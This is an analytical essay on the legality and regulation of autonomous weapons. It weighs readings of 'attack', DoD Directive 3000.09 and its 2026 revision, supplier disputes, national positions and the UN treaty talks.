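Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition doesn't settle whether a robot that fires four bursts in one night has carried out four attacks or one. On the narrow reading, each burst is an attack, and someone has to consider the target and the likely civilian harm each time. On the broad reading, releasing the robot into an area is the attack, and the commander makes these judgements once, beforehand.

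Suppose a commander's staff expect three enemy armoured carriers on a road during the night. They estimate a 5 percent chance that a bus carrying ten evacuees will be beside one of the carriers when the robot fires, and that all ten would then die. The expected toll is 0.5 civilian deaths for three carriers, which the staff might reasonably accept. At two in the morning, the robot is about to fire on a carrier with the bus beside it. On the narrow reading, the attack would now destroy one carrier and kill ten civilians, so the robot should probably hold fire. On the broad reading, the ten deaths don't make the attack unlawful, because the staff's judgement was reasonable when they made it at dusk.

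Even then, someone watching would have to call off the attack on seeing the bus. But if the link is down, nobody sees the bus. An army shouldn't be able to escape this duty by choosing not to watch, and the requirement to take feasible precautions partly prevents that, though it helps less when the enemy has cut the link.

Both readings have some support. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole, and several of its allies made similar declarations. Artillery crews also treat a barrage of many shells as one attack. But according to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, an attack by a mine occurs when the mine immediately endangers someone, which may be months after soldiers laid it. A robot waiting beside a path is more like a mine than a barrage. The treaty also forbids treating clearly separate military targets in a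 town or village as a single target, so a commander can't release a robot into a village and count everyone it finds there as part of one target.

If each burst is an attack and only people can make the legal judgements, then specified target sets and pre-programmed rules of engagement are unlawful almost everywhere. The exception would be a search so short and small that the commander can foresee every shot, such as a few seconds over a 150 m circle of open desert. If the release is the attack, both can be lawful for as long as the commander has good reason to expect the robot to fire only at lawful targets.

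Supporters of pre-programmed rules of engagement can also accept that each burst is an attack and argue that the software makes the required checks every time, on human orders. This is plausible for checking whether the target is inside the permitted area, but not for judging whether the harm is excessive, which depends on what a reasonable commander would think of that particular situation.

Both readings fail at their extremes. Treating every bullet as a separate attack would mean that nobody could lawfully fire a machine gun, while allowing a release to last a month would let a commander consider the law only once. If a staff authorised a month-long release on the road that the civilian logging machine uses, it would be planning an attack in which it expected the robot to meet a civilian vehicle repeatedly. A sensible limit is how long the facts the commander relied on are likely to stay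 true, which may be hours on a closed front-line road but only minutes on a path that villagers use.

### Schmitt and Thurnher against a ban

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, made the best-known legal case against a ban on autonomous weapons in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They separate two questions that campaigners often combine. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, but even a lawful weapon can be unlawful to use in a particular place. An autonomous weapon that can't tell tanks from tractors could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert with no tractors, so its poor recognition is a reason to restrict its use rather than ban it.

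On proportionality, Schmitt and Thurnher accept that software can't yet judge the value of a military target. They propose that people set cautious limits on civilian harm in advance for particular kinds of target and situation. Armies already use the type of bomb and building to estimate how many civilians a strike may kill. Schmitt and Thurnher also agree that the precautions rule would forbid an autonomous weapon whenever another available weapon would do the same job with less harm to civilians.

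Whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC believes this makes it difficult to predict and limit the weapon's effects, and so to comply with the rules that protect civilians. It doesn't claim that existing law bans every such weapon. It wants states to adopt new bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones. It would confine the rest to places without civilians, limit how long and over what area they operate, and require that a person be able to intervene.

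The positions of Schmitt and Thurnher and of the ICRC lead to nearly the same result in the desert, but they differ on whether an autonomous weapon may attack people. Schmitt and Thurnher would allow it to attack soldiers if it could recognise them reliably enough for the place where it was used. The ICRC would forbid this even if every person in range was a soldier.

Schmitt and Thurnher are right that a weapon isn't unlawful just because it would make mistakes somewhere else. But their examples give little support for using an armed robot on a wooded path. Their way of limiting civilian harm depends on estimating who will be nearby, which a planner can do better for a building that analysts have watched for a week than for a path at three in the morning. The ICRC's simple ban on targeting people would be easier to enforce than a rule about reliability, but it would also forbid some attacks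 that kill only soldiers who are still fighting.

### Who is legally liable

Moral blame and legal liability can differ. To convict someone of attacking civilians, the International Criminal Court must prove intent and knowledge. Knowledge includes awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who leaves a robot on the village road after reading that half its flags are wrong could hardly call the resulting deaths accidental. If the robot wrongly flagged only one person in 5,400, the commander would almost certainly not be guilty, even if it killed a villager on its first night.

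A commander who should have read the test results but didn't falls between these cases. Carelessness is often a disciplinary offence, but not usually a war crime.

Command responsibility covers superiors who knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop them. The doctrine doesn't fit robots well, because a robot can't commit a crime, though people sometimes suggest that it makes commanders liable for their robots. It could apply to a battalion commander who learns that a company is leaving robots on a path full of villagers and does nothing. The officer who ordered the robots onto the path is liable for that order, like anyone who orders an unlawful attack.

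State responsibility is broader than individual criminal liability because a state answers for what its armed forces do, generally without proof that a particular soldier meant harm. It owes compensation if it broke the law, and a software fault is no defence. But if the army took every feasible precaution and its mistake was reasonable, the state may have broken no rule, and the family of a villager killed by that mistake would depend on a voluntary payment.

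Article 36 of the treaty, from which the campaign group takes its name, also obliges members to examine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Software complicates these reviews because an update that corrects one error can introduce another, so a weapon may behave differently after it has passed.

### What the US directive demands

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose first version Ashton Carter issued as deputy secretary of defense in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require approval for each shot.

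In a 2018 working paper for the UN's expert group, the United States explained what it means by "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It distinguished judgement about using force from manual control of a weapon, and pointed out that an operator who approves every recommendation by reflex exercises very little judgement. That is a fair criticism of weak endorsement. But the word "appropriate" lets officials decide how much judgement is enough, and a commander's order at dusk might qualify.

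The directive constrains autonomous weapons mainly through senior review, the two rounds of approval that such a weapon normally needs. Three officials must agree in each round, and the undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The weapon needs a new review if later changes to its software, mission, surroundings or target set go substantially beyond what the officials approved. Moving a robot from an empty minefield to a village road could be such a change.

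The department exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against urgent or massed attacks by materiel targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against materiel targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets

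Endorsement and designation fall under the first exemption only if the robot has no autonomous mode. A robot that needs human approval for every shot while its link works, but switches to a specified target set when the link fails, has such a mode and so needs the review. Combatant commanders may not modify an exempt robot to work that way without specific approval.

The exemption for defending robots is wider than the one for defending bases and crewed vehicles, which requires the weapon to be intercepting a time-critical or saturation attack. The department left that condition out for robots, so the exemption could cover a robot that fires by itself at a crewed armoured carrier threatening it, as well as one that shoots down drones. The operator must also be able to stop the attack before unacceptable damage occurs, so a robot that had lost its link to the operator would no longer clearly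 qualify.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. ETO AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any such waiver, giving the reasons for it and its expected duration.

It is hard to judge how well the review works. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review (DefenseScoop, 2023). The prospect of a review may have discouraged risky designs, or the exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted to build.

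The department's testing rules are demanding but set no specific threshold for passing. They require "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Tests should therefore include simple deceptions, such as people hiding under cardboard boxes. The department also aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which is a weaker standard than Simpson and Müller's condition that the risk to non-combatants be as low as technology allows.

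### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI in national security. It requires an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* still described the update as yet to come. By early December there was no reliable public report that the Pentagon had issued it, although no official had confirmed that it was late. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public text, and its replacement may be unfinished, or finished but unpublished.

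The memorandum gives few clues about the replacement. It asks for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Read strictly, this definition would count against a robot that keeps choosing targets after its link fails, because nobody can monitor or correct it until contact returns.

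Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) speculates that the update may relax the rules for lower-risk weapons while keeping a human in the loop for lethal ones. The 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop, so requiring one for lethal weapons would tighten the rules. CSIS wants the definitions to cover the whole chain of software that leads to an attack. That would matter for endorsement, because a robot's gun may need a person's approval while separate software in a command post selects which figures that person sees.

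The directive requires rigorous tests of weapons that contain AI, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI. It leaves the detailed standards to other offices, one of which has been short of staff. Government auditors found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI team had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan.

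The department is preparing to use many more uncrewed weapons. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The services were due to receive instructions on career fields for robotics by 4 December. Such career fields could help reduce the rapid turnover that Hawley criticised in Patriot units.

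The April 2026 targeting doctrine mentions completely autonomous systems, which suggests the same conclusion. But doctrine guides how staffs plan attacks and doesn't remove the senior review.

Congress may set a limit in law, which would be harder to change than a directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. But "authority" could mean approving every burst of fire or giving one order for the whole night. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes the final bill as still under negotiation.

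### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Early in 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. A US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

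The dispute was about whether a supplier may set a stricter limit than the law does. Because the meaning of "attack" is unsettled, "any lawful use" could include a robot that fires all night at a target set. The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a company might switch off software that soldiers depend on in battle, and the June memorandum forbids arrangements that would let it do so. But the rule also prevents a manufacturer from disabling its robots without the government's knowledge and approval, even if it discovers that they mistake stretchers for rifles. A delay in approval could endanger both soldiers and villagers.

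### British, Ukrainian, Russian, Chinese and Israeli positions

The British defence ministry's 2024 rules on AI call for "appropriate human oversight", while Britain's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. British policy applies this involvement to a weapon's whole life, from design to use. Human approval of every shot would satisfy the policy, but careful choices about the target set, area and time might also be enough.

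Ukraine's position is clearer from its practice than from any formal doctrine. Its soldiers mostly endorse shots from ground robots or designate targets for drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a logical and inevitable next step. His prediction didn't commit Ukraine to a criterion for when a weapon may fire.

Russia has argued in the UN talks that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. It voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. A government that takes this view can say it controls almost any weapon, including a drone with no radio, such as the one that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

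China supports a ban in principle, but only on a very narrow class of weapon. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a robot with "armed people" as its target set would be acceptable as long as somebody could turn it off.

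Israel has opposed a new treaty and argued that existing law is enough. In the talks, it has preferred the term "human judgement" to "meaningful human control". This is close to the American position and would allow target sets that a commander had judged suitable beforehand.

These phrases are too general for an engineer to determine whether a gun may fire when its link fails. NATO's principles are no more specific. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The Cove reports that 42 states jointly supported "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Those states would still need to agree whether a decision made at dusk can count as meaningful human control over a shot fired at three in the morning.

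### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate largely on states that used this rule to prevent progress.

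In September 2026, the convention's expert group completed a text on the "elements for an instrument", which include human judgement and control. The group's drafts from 2025 had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording combines "judgement", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term most campaigners want. It probably became acceptable because it doesn't specify when the person must act. The group also left open whether the instrument should be legally binding.

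A committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five in October to call for negotiations on an instrument. The vote is not binding, and the states that develop and use these weapons have more influence on the result than their number suggests.

The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Campaigners wanted them to negotiate a binding protocol within one year, and the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

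Even if the group finishes on time and recommends a binding protocol, the new rules could take effect in about mid-2029 at the earliest, because under the convention a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it. It would bind only the states that accept it, so an army whose government does not accept it could continue to operate under existing law.

The table compares the four criteria under each reading of "attack", under the 2023 directive and under the rules the ICRC wants. It applies only to targets that are otherwise lawful.

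| Criterion | Each shot is an attack | The whole release is one attack | US directive of 2023 | ICRC's proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-shot endorsement | Lawful if the operator has enough time and information to judge | Same | No senior review if the robot has no autonomous mode | Outside the proposed limits |
| Human designation | Lawful while the facts the operator relied on still hold | Same, so the mark needs an expiry | No senior review if the robot has no autonomous mode | Outside the proposed limits if a person chose the particular target |
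| Specified target set | Unlawful unless the commander can foresee each shot | Lawful where the commander has good reason to expect only lawful targets to match | Senior review, unless an exemption or waiver applies | Ban on sets of people; limits on place, time and supervision for military objects |
| Pre-programmed ROE | Unlawful if a person must judge each shot; arguable if software may apply that judgement | Lawful if the rules cope with surrender, doubt and civilian harm in that place | Senior review, unless an exemption or waiver applies | Same as for target sets, however good the rules are |
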